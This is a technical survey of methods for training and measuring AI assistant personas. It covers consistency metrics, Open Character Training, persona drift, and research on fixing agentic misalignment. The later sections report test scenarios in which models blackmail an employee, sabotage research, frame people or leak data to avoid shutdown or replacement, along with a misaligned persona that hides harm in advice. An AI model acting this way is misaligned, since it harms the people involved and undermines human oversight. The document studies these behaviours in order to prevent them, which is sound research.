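The most direct measure is the share of responses in which a judge model finds a given trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) have the judge sort responses into those that show the trait, those that don't, and those that are incoherent or badly repetitive. They discard a test if a quarter or more of the responses fall into the last group, because an incoherent model could otherwise be mistaken for one with a weak character. A developer who suspects that the model's voice changes between prompts can compute the share separately for trivia, coding and personal questions.

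Trait rates cover only the traits someone thought to look for. Asking the model to describe itself doesn't help much, because models' self-reports match people's impressions of them only weakly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) instead measures revealed preferences. The system prompt names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user's question, and a judge model works out which trait it chose.

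With about 150 traits and 25,000 answers, Maiya and colleagues can rate the traits as chess federations rate players, with Elo scores. If two traits have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the usual Elo formula gives the probability that the model chooses A as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A trait with a lead of 200 points therefore wins about 76% of the time. If a model has no strong preference for any trait, its scores cluster near the middle, so the spread of scores is one way to measure blandness.

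For long conversations, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge $J$ that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. Let $P$ be the description of the character and $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ the model's replies. Two of their scores are

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t) \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

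Prompt-to-line consistency, $C_{\text{prompt}}$, is the share of replies that fit the description. Line-to-line consistency, $C_{\text{line}}$, compares each reply with all earlier ones and gives it a 0 if it contradicts any of them. A third score uses questions about the character, such as whether a patient avoids crowds, and checks after every turn whether the conversation so far still implies the right answers.

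These scores can differ widely. In casual conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency. It hardly ever contradicted itself, yet more than a third of its replies didn't fit its assigned character. Prompt-to-line consistency is the better measure when a model gradually loses its character, and the developer should plot it by turn because an average doesn't show when the loss happened.

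The judge's verdicts need checking as well. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other 73% of the time. The text gives 77% and 69%. By either pair of figures, the judge seems about as reliable as a person, but on the question-based score in casual conversation it agreed with people only 49.6% of the time, no better than chance.

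### LIMA and what a thousand examples teach

The idea that a small set of demonstrations can fix a model's style owes much to LIMA, a 2023 paper in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 curated examples. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

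Later work has supported parts of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which SFT mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens and left the meaning alone. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis never defined its terms. Its supporters have pointed to small datasets, small parameter changes and clever prompts, which are evidence for different claims. The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that can adapt a model to a task. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

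Style is also hard to separate from substance. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that only changes the style of answers, mainly by organizing them into ordered steps. Adding this part to a base model made its answers correct more often, because a reply that opens with "To find" tends to go on to work through the problem. Most of the effect was in the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues also found for safety training.

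Going by LIMA's result, a thousand examples can probably teach a model to sound sarcastic. But a character involves much more than a format, and LIMA's hypothesis doesn't predict how the model will behave on prompts unlike the demonstrations.

A small set of examples can also increase the sameness it was meant to reduce. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) added metaphor-writing examples to the LIMA data and fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The examples could reveal and amplify a tendency to converge on the same ideas that was already latent in the base model, but they couldn't introduce new convergence. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that traits such as both-sides framing persist after the examples that seem to teach them are removed.

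### Imitating people

Preference training is one likely source of blandness. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an argument that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, so training on their choices makes a model more likely to produce it.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, measured blandness in replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. They sorted replies into five approaches: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that enables bad choices, and harsh cynicism. If $p_i$ is the share of replies that take approach $i$, the effective number of approaches is

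$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This score is 5 if a model uses all five equally and 1 if it uses only one. A model that supports 95% of the time and challenges 5% scores 1.22. Human replies scored 3.87. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 1.01 and 1.45, because at least 91% of their replies were supportive, compared with 46% of the human replies.

In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 26.9% of the base model's replies were supportive. SFT raised the share to 70.2% and DPO raised it to 78.2%, but it fell to 74.0% in the finished model. Most of the increase came with SFT, though the SFT data may only have brought out a manner the model already had.

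Fine-tuning on what people wrote can make a model's replies more varied but worse. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Olmo model in three ways, and its effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to more than 4. But when the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were merely cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each fine-tuned version above the original model only about a quarter of the time. Training on the human replies alone also lowered the model's score by 23 points on a test of following instructions and by 18 on school mathematics.

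Taking the approach from people and the wording from Olmo worked better. A language model reconstructed a possible rationale for each human reply. Olmo then wrote three replies with this guidance and three without it, and a judge picked the one whose approach was closest to the human reply's. SFT on 1,825 replies chosen this way, with the guidance removed from the prompt, taught Olmo to choose an approach for itself. OpenAI removes the safety policy from its safe-completion data in the same way. A round of RL then rewarded Olmo for the quality of its advice.

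| Training | Challenges the user when warranted | Challenges the user when unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human replies (three versions) | 52.6–55.5% | 11.5–14.5% |
| SFT on guided model replies | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, then RL for quality | 51.0% | 6.4% |

In a second study, 159 people ranked the final model above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% for what the user would want to hear now. They also saw slightly more potential for harm in the final model's replies, although the judge models had predicted less harm. The improvement is real but modest, and it was measured on single replies to strangers' problems.

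The original Olmo model's activations already contained much of the information needed to recognise when a situation called for a challenge. A linear probe on its activations from before it began its reply correctly identified 75% of these situations, but only 5% of the model's replies to them were constructive challenges. Demonstrations may therefore need to teach the model less about recognising these situations than about acting on them.

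### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is dry, candid and interested in people's work. A user pastes in a cover letter, says it is the ninth draft, and asks whether it is ready to send.

| Kind of answer | Response |
|---|---|
| Bland | Your cover letter looks great! It is clear and professional. You might tailor it to the company and proofread it once more. Good luck! |
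| Surface style | Nine drafts? Tolstoy would be worried about you. Your letter is clear and professional. You might tailor it to the company and proofread it once more. Break a leg, Hemingway. |
| Character | Send it today, after one cut. Your first paragraph says you are excited to apply, which they will have guessed. Open with the weekend you spent rebuilding the stockroom system. A tenth draft would only be for your nerves. |

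Without the jokes, the surface-style answer would be the same as the bland one, but the character answer would still contain a decision, a specific cut and a reason, because the assistant read the letter and was willing to be frank about it.

If every demonstration has a quip at each end and ordinary advice in the middle, a model can reach a low training loss by learning to add quips. Kim and Kim saw something similar when "Thank you for asking!" became a marker for safety responses. To predict answers that depend on the character, the model has to represent what this assistant would notice and care about. The demonstrations should therefore include prompts where the character leads to a different answer, and some where the character wouldn't joke at all, such as a message about a death in the family.

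### Open Character Training

Companies have trained their assistants' characters for years without publishing the full method. Maiya and colleagues built the first open version and tried it on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The method starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. In the humorous constitution, for instance, the assistant says it is not afraid to tease gently. The researchers wrote 11 constitutions, one for each persona: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, and misaligned. The misaligned persona hides harm in advice that looks helpful, and the researchers included it to study how such characters behave.

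The next stage uses DPO, with prompts from LIMA and from a new set written to bring out each trait. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen responses with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training writes the rejected responses to the same prompts without the constitution. These pairs train the model to prefer answers in character over its own default.

The last stage is SFT on what the researchers call introspective data. The model writes about itself in response to ten prompts, 1,000 times each, which produces 10,000 texts. One prompt asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, in which both sides have the same persona. In one, two sarcastic models discussed in detail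 how paint dries. The model trains on all 12,000 texts once.

Unlike ordinary style demonstrations, many of these texts describe the character instead of using it to help someone, and the model adds details that aren't in the constitution. Maiya and colleagues think this is why the stage helps, though they haven't tested the explanation.

Character training doesn't have to change what a model will and won't do. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its sarcastic and loving versions all declined to help. The original refused flatly, the sarcastic version joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and pointed to legal supplements, and the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches.

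### Results, and what the SFT stage adds

Training changed the models' revealed preferences broadly. Models trained on the loving or flourishing constitution chose arrogance and similar traits less often, even though the constitutions describe only wanted behaviour. Training on the loving constitution also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait scores from 0.44 to 0.87.

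To test robustness, the researchers added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 ordinary prompts. A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had written each answer. They compared character training with a system prompt containing the persona and with activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it writes. Models with only a system prompt often dropped the character and sounded like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average, and better with the introspective stage than without it.

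A second test shows more clearly what the SFT stage contributes. The original, untrained model answers a question, so the conversation opens in the wrong voice. The user then says "Tell me more", and the trained model replies. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly. The other rows show how often a judge model found the fully trained model more coherent than an alternative.

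| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to character, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Returns to character, DPO and introspective SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The SFT stage clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show that introspection is the reason. The stage also gives the model 12,000 more examples, including long conversations, which may explain the gain on a second-turn test. A fair control would replace the introspective texts with the same amount of ordinary dialogue in character. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the coherence judge, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based graders could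 introduce bias and circularity.

They conclude that character training doesn't reduce general ability unless the character calls for it. The misaligned character, for example, is meant to give subtly wrong answers. This conclusion is mostly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. Both drops are several times the reported error.

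The wording of the description also matters. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to be cautious with money and other resources. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision…". They also compared character training with SFT and DPO on worked answers to multiple-choice gambles. When the question format changed, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked answers. On two Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better. The Qwen result suggests that demonstrations in one format may teach the format, although the study trained an attitude to risk rather than a voice.

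Later training can undo some of this work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that a trained character partly survives RL that rewards breaking its rules, but doesn't stop the model from learning to break them.

### A voice that changes between prompts

If a model answers one version of a prompt well, it can supply the target for the other versions. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take a plain prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, which adds something that shouldn't affect the answer. The model answers the plain prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answer $y$ to the altered one:

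$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. For the quiz companion, $x$ could be a plain question about the Moon, which the model answers sarcastically, and $x'$ could be the same question with a mention of homework. Nobody has to write a sarcastic answer, and the target is always in the model's current voice.

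Irpan and colleagues tested this on sycophancy and on disguised harmful requests, not on voice. In the sycophancy test, the altered prompt said that the user preferred a wrong answer. Training on the model's own answers to the unaltered prompt made all five models less likely to go along with the user, without lowering their general knowledge scores. Training on years-old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse on nearly every comparison. In the test of disguised requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled 2.9% of the clearly harmful ones after training, down from 67.8%. It also answered noticeably fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Older answers were not consistently worse in this test, perhaps because they came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much more similar to the model being trained.

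Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, came closer to testing persona. If a conversation opens with enough biographical facts about someone, a model may start to answer as that person, even when each fact is harmless. The team built 200 training pairs in which the prompt included facts about Hitler and the target was the model's answer to the same question without those facts. They mixed in 200 Alpaca examples. After training, Gemma 3 27B no longer took on any of 44 identities, 43 of which were not in the training data. Few style datasets generalize this well. The test shows that a model can keep its default identity, but a steady tone may be harder to maintain.

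Consistency training teaches a model to copy its own behavior on the plain prompt, so a bland model becomes more reliably bland. A developer whose model is both bland and inconsistent should correct the blandness first. The developer also has to decide which differences between prompts are irrelevant. A mention of homework is irrelevant, but a sarcastic companion should change its tone for a user whose father has just died. Training pairs that ignored this difference would teach the model to be callous.

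Steadiness can also carry over to situations where it does harm. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.49 to 0.87. They think it learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training for warmth can affect safety too, so a change of character needs the same safety tests as any other fine-tuning.

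### A character that fades

Models tend to lose a character assigned in a system prompt as the conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over long dialogues, models' knowledge, style and consistency in a role all declined, and the models moved back towards their default personality. The decline was steeper when the conversation involved completing a task. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows, so it influences the next reply less.

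The default assistant persona can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked Qwen 3 32B's activations through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed close to the usual assistant character in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, so a developer who tests only on coding would miss the drift.

In ordinary SFT, the earlier turns in each training example come from the dataset and are all in character. When the model is in use, it generates those turns itself, and one generic reply makes the next more likely to be generic. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains on conversations that the model generates.

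Their method is self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a full character profile of about 2,000 tokens, and the student sees a summary of about 100. The student writes a reply, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for every token of it. With $\pi_S$ for the student, $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $D$ for KL divergence, the loss is

$$\sum_k \Big[(1-\alpha_k)\,D(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) + \alpha_k\,D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)\Big]$$

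The weight $\alpha_k$ is near 0 where the teacher gives one token a high probability, for instance in a catchphrase, and the first term pushes the student towards that token. The weight is near 1 where many words would be suitable, as in a greeting, and the second term preserves variety. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, which keeps the target from changing too quickly. Training also includes a small amount of ordinary SFT on written dialogues throughout.

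Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on characters from novels and compared several methods, including their own implementation of Abdulhai and colleagues' RL method. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency out of 100.

| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn RL | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

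At ten turns the methods are fairly close, and a developer who tested no further might reasonably choose SFT for its simplicity. At 60 turns SFT is 23 points behind self-distillation. Copying a separate model ten times the size led to a fall of 16.5 points, so a stronger teacher did not make up for leaving out the student's own conversations.

The exact gaps are less certain because each result seems to come from a single training run, and the researchers' version of the RL method may not be the best one. All the models worked from the short summary in testing, which favors a method designed for it. SFT still helps, since removing it from the self-distillation loss lowered the average score on a role-play benchmark from 3.51 to 3.38 out of 5. SFT alone scored 3.00.

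The RL method rewards each reply for its consistency with the character, a measure called prompt-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues developed the method for simulated users, such as the patients used to train counselling systems, because a model without this training often stops acting depressed a few turns after being asked to play a depressed patient. Compared with the original Llama model, consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. RL also did better than SFT on all three. However, the main test used the same measure as the reward, and the researchers point out that this measure can penalise a character who changes for a good reason.

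A developer limited to SFT can borrow part of this approach, for example by letting the model hold long conversations, finding the replies where it slips out of character, and writing in-character replies to the turns that follow. If the loss is masked on the slip, the model would learn to return to character without learning to leave it. This is the persona equivalent of Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The "Tell me more" test suggests that models can learn it, but none of these experiments tried it separately.

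### From one subject to others

Most sets of style demonstrations cover only a few subjects, so the developer needs to know how well the style will carry over to others. Mukherjee and colleagues studied this with two bad traits, unsafe advice and excessive flattery. They fine-tuned five models on answers that showed one of the traits in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often it appeared there and in other domains, such as home repairs.

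The two rates follow a simple pattern. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of the trait in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another domain. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6 for some pair of domains. A model that shows the trait 50% of the time in the training domain should then show it about 31% of the time in the other, and one at 90% should show it about 61% of the time.

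For each pair of domains, models of different sizes and families fell close to the same line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line. For example, training for less time reduced the trait in every domain.

Predicting a new model's results from those of the other models worked very well for flattery (median $R^2$ of 0.94) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67). One exception was Olmo 3, whose unsafe advice spread to medicine with a slope of 0.16 after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

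Training only some of the layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Whichever layers were trained, flattery spread to other domains almost as much as if they had been in the training data.

Both traits are faults, and Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to limit their spread. Developers of a persona usually want its traits to spread, and applying the result to a harmless voice is an inference. If the pattern holds, tuning the learning rate won't close the gap for a companion that is sarcastic in 90% of its trivia answers and 40% of its science answers. More training on trivia would make the science answers sarcastic more often, but only by pushing the trivia figure even higher. Adding some science demonstrations is probably the better fix, and the developer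 can check it by measuring how often the companion is sarcastic in a subject that none of the demonstrations cover.

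## Examples close to the failure, or examples that teach reasons

A developer who knows that an AI companion isn't sarcastic enough about science can add sarcastic science answers. Many failures are harder to pin down, because the situation in which someone noticed the failure may be one of hundreds where it occurs. The developer then has to decide how closely the new examples should resemble that situation. They can train on near-copies of it, or they can train on quite different situations, with responses that explain why one course of action is better than another, and hope that the model applies the same reasons where it used to fail.

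Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of example in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of how Anthropic corrected a serious fault in its Claude 4 models.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic found the fault in 2025 by running models as autonomous agents in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model reads company email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

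Kutasov and colleagues measured the failure with three scenarios, each of which gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

The researchers considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training for helpful and harmless behaviour might have rewarded such acts by accident. Other training, such as training for coding, might have produced them as a side effect. Or, in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model might have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining.

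The researchers concluded that the cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas the model acts through tools in the test scenarios. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to act. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with the safety training having mainly affected the Claude character. Training the base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate of misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't written about blackmail and the later fine-tuning was unchanged. More RL for harmlessness improved behaviour too, which would be unexpected if that training were the cause.

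This last result is fair evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the RL runs used harmlessness tasks rather than coding or mathematics. The stories show that new data can correct the fault, but not what caused it. The gap is still the most likely explanation. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness chats, the model improved faster on the three scenarios, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

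### Near-copies and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on near-copies of the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. SFT on these transcripts lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then changed the responses but kept the same kind of scenario. While generating the new responses, they added a passage to the system prompt describing an AI that opposes deception, is open about its uncertainty and is willing to leave final decisions to people. They removed the passage before training, as OpenAI does with the safety policy in its safe-completion data. The assistant made the same choices as before but now discussed their ethics. In a transcript generated without the passage, an AI that inspects damaged ships spends most of its answer on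 the technical case against a rival system, then briefly declines to sabotage it. In one generated with it, an AI that could falsify performance data calls this deception, objects that the comparison is unfair, and plans to raise the matter through proper channels. Training on the responses generated with the passage cut the rate to about 3%.

A third dataset moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In these "difficult advice" chats, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the threshold at which automated defences need human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. It suggests letting automation act without approval only where its actions are easy to reverse.

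| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the larger set of near-copies, with about 1/28 of the tokens. It also led to less misaligned behaviour overall than either size of near-copy set in a broader automated assessment.

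Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones it trained on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained on the newer kind of data. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

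Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the data matter more than the actions, but part of the gain may come from how unfamiliar the responses were to the model. Claude had generated the ordinary responses in the first set of transcripts itself, so training on them with the SFT loss would have changed the model very little. Responses written under a special system prompt are less familiar to the model, so they would have changed it more whatever they contained. A control with equally unfamiliar responses and no ethical reasoning would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

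### Writing the advice examples

The pipeline for the advice data has six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. For each section, generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
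5. Generate a response, with a system prompt that encourages the model to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as well as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this work because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the fault. The guidance for improving prompts is mostly about making them realistic. Claude's invented users introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and organised their messages too neatly.

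Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of unethical choices from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no further training. So the advice chats with first-draft answers did no better than near-copies of the test with ordinary answers, which had lowered the rate to 15%. Making the examples less like the test evidently didn't help by itself, so a developer with a limited budget should spend it on the answers.

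A Google DeepMind team came to the same view in June 2026 after trying a similar recipe on Gemini 3 Flash. The team recommends saving the most expensive model for criticising and rewriting the responses. SFT on the team's advice-style chats improved Gemini's behaviour on four tests unlike the training data. In one, Gemini plays a therapist and another model plays a client with delusions who tries to get Gemini to confirm them.

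The same team found that examples can be good individually but make a bad dataset together. It wrote chats in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each chat was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team now has a language model read batches of examples and list recurring patterns, then counts how often each pattern appears across the dataset. This takes less compute than retraining, and it would work equally well for refusals and style demonstrations.

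### Teaching the constitution through documents

A chat example shows what the assistant does in one situation. To teach the constitution more directly, Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data. Claude proposed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand narrower ones. It then wrote drafts, which a fresh copy of Claude rewrote. The instructions were to include some critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones. A short round of SFT on general chats then turned the model into an assistant.

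To compare formats, the researchers converted documents into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly reworded version of the document became the assistant's answer. Training on the documents led to better recall of the constitution and fewer fabrications about it than training on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the model learned from each format earlier, though they say they don't fully understand it. The model learned many true facts from documents in pretraining, whereas it learned mostly how the assistant behaves from chats. If an assistant in a chat states unfamiliar facts about itself, the model could learn that the facts are true or that this assistant makes things up when asked about itself. Either lesson makes the demonstrated tokens more likely,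 so the loss doesn't favour the right one.

A large set of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the dataset reached 350 million tokens. These rates can't be compared with the 22% above, which is an average over three tests of a finished model. The models here started from the base version and had only a little general fine-tuning.

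About 12,000 of the texts were stories that narrate an AI character's thoughts as well as its actions. The researchers wanted to show good mental health, so the characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar acts by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It isn't clear whether the psychological content was responsible, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

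Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. However, they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can apparently learn a lot about a character without fully adopting it. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the combination of documents and demonstrations on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. Before the usual fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

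In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the base Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then on identical chats in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After training on the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

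The researchers then applied the method to agentic misalignment. In their test, a model handles a company's email, comes across information that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The SFT data contained only single-turn conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful acts | Qwen3-32B: harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
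| SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the SFT came close to this result alone. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as much SFT data to reach the same level as without them. This advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. On Qwen3, SFT with written-out reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods brought the rate close to zero.

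The researchers also compared three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful acts, but explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a safety rule to excuse breaking it. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore come from the extra guidance, but probably not all of it.

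There is also some evidence that this approach can help with unsafe answers. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small sets of added parameters on text consistent with a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests, yet the adapters made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safety training, especially in long conversations. Increasing an adapter's strength also made the model comply with fewer harmless requests, so the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal remains.

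### Where reasons and documents did less

Khursheed and colleagues similarly compared rules and reasons and found almost no difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from America's interests. The resulting models scored about the same on tests of misalignment and honesty. After RL that rewarded harmful answers, all three were about equally likely to argue that their rules didn't apply.

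This conflicts with the finding that explanations make models less likely to reinterpret their rules. The quality of the reasons may explain the conflict. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which does little to explain why harming people is wrong. Each constitution also had only one training run. The result is good evidence that adding just any reason to a rule isn't enough, but weaker evidence about the effect of good reasons.

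A bigger worry for developers is that a few contrary examples can cancel what the documents teach. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 SFT examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the SFT examples (2%) with ones that favoured low cost over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

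The documents also produced only partial compliance with rules that the SFT data never demonstrated. For two such rules, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, while a smaller Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

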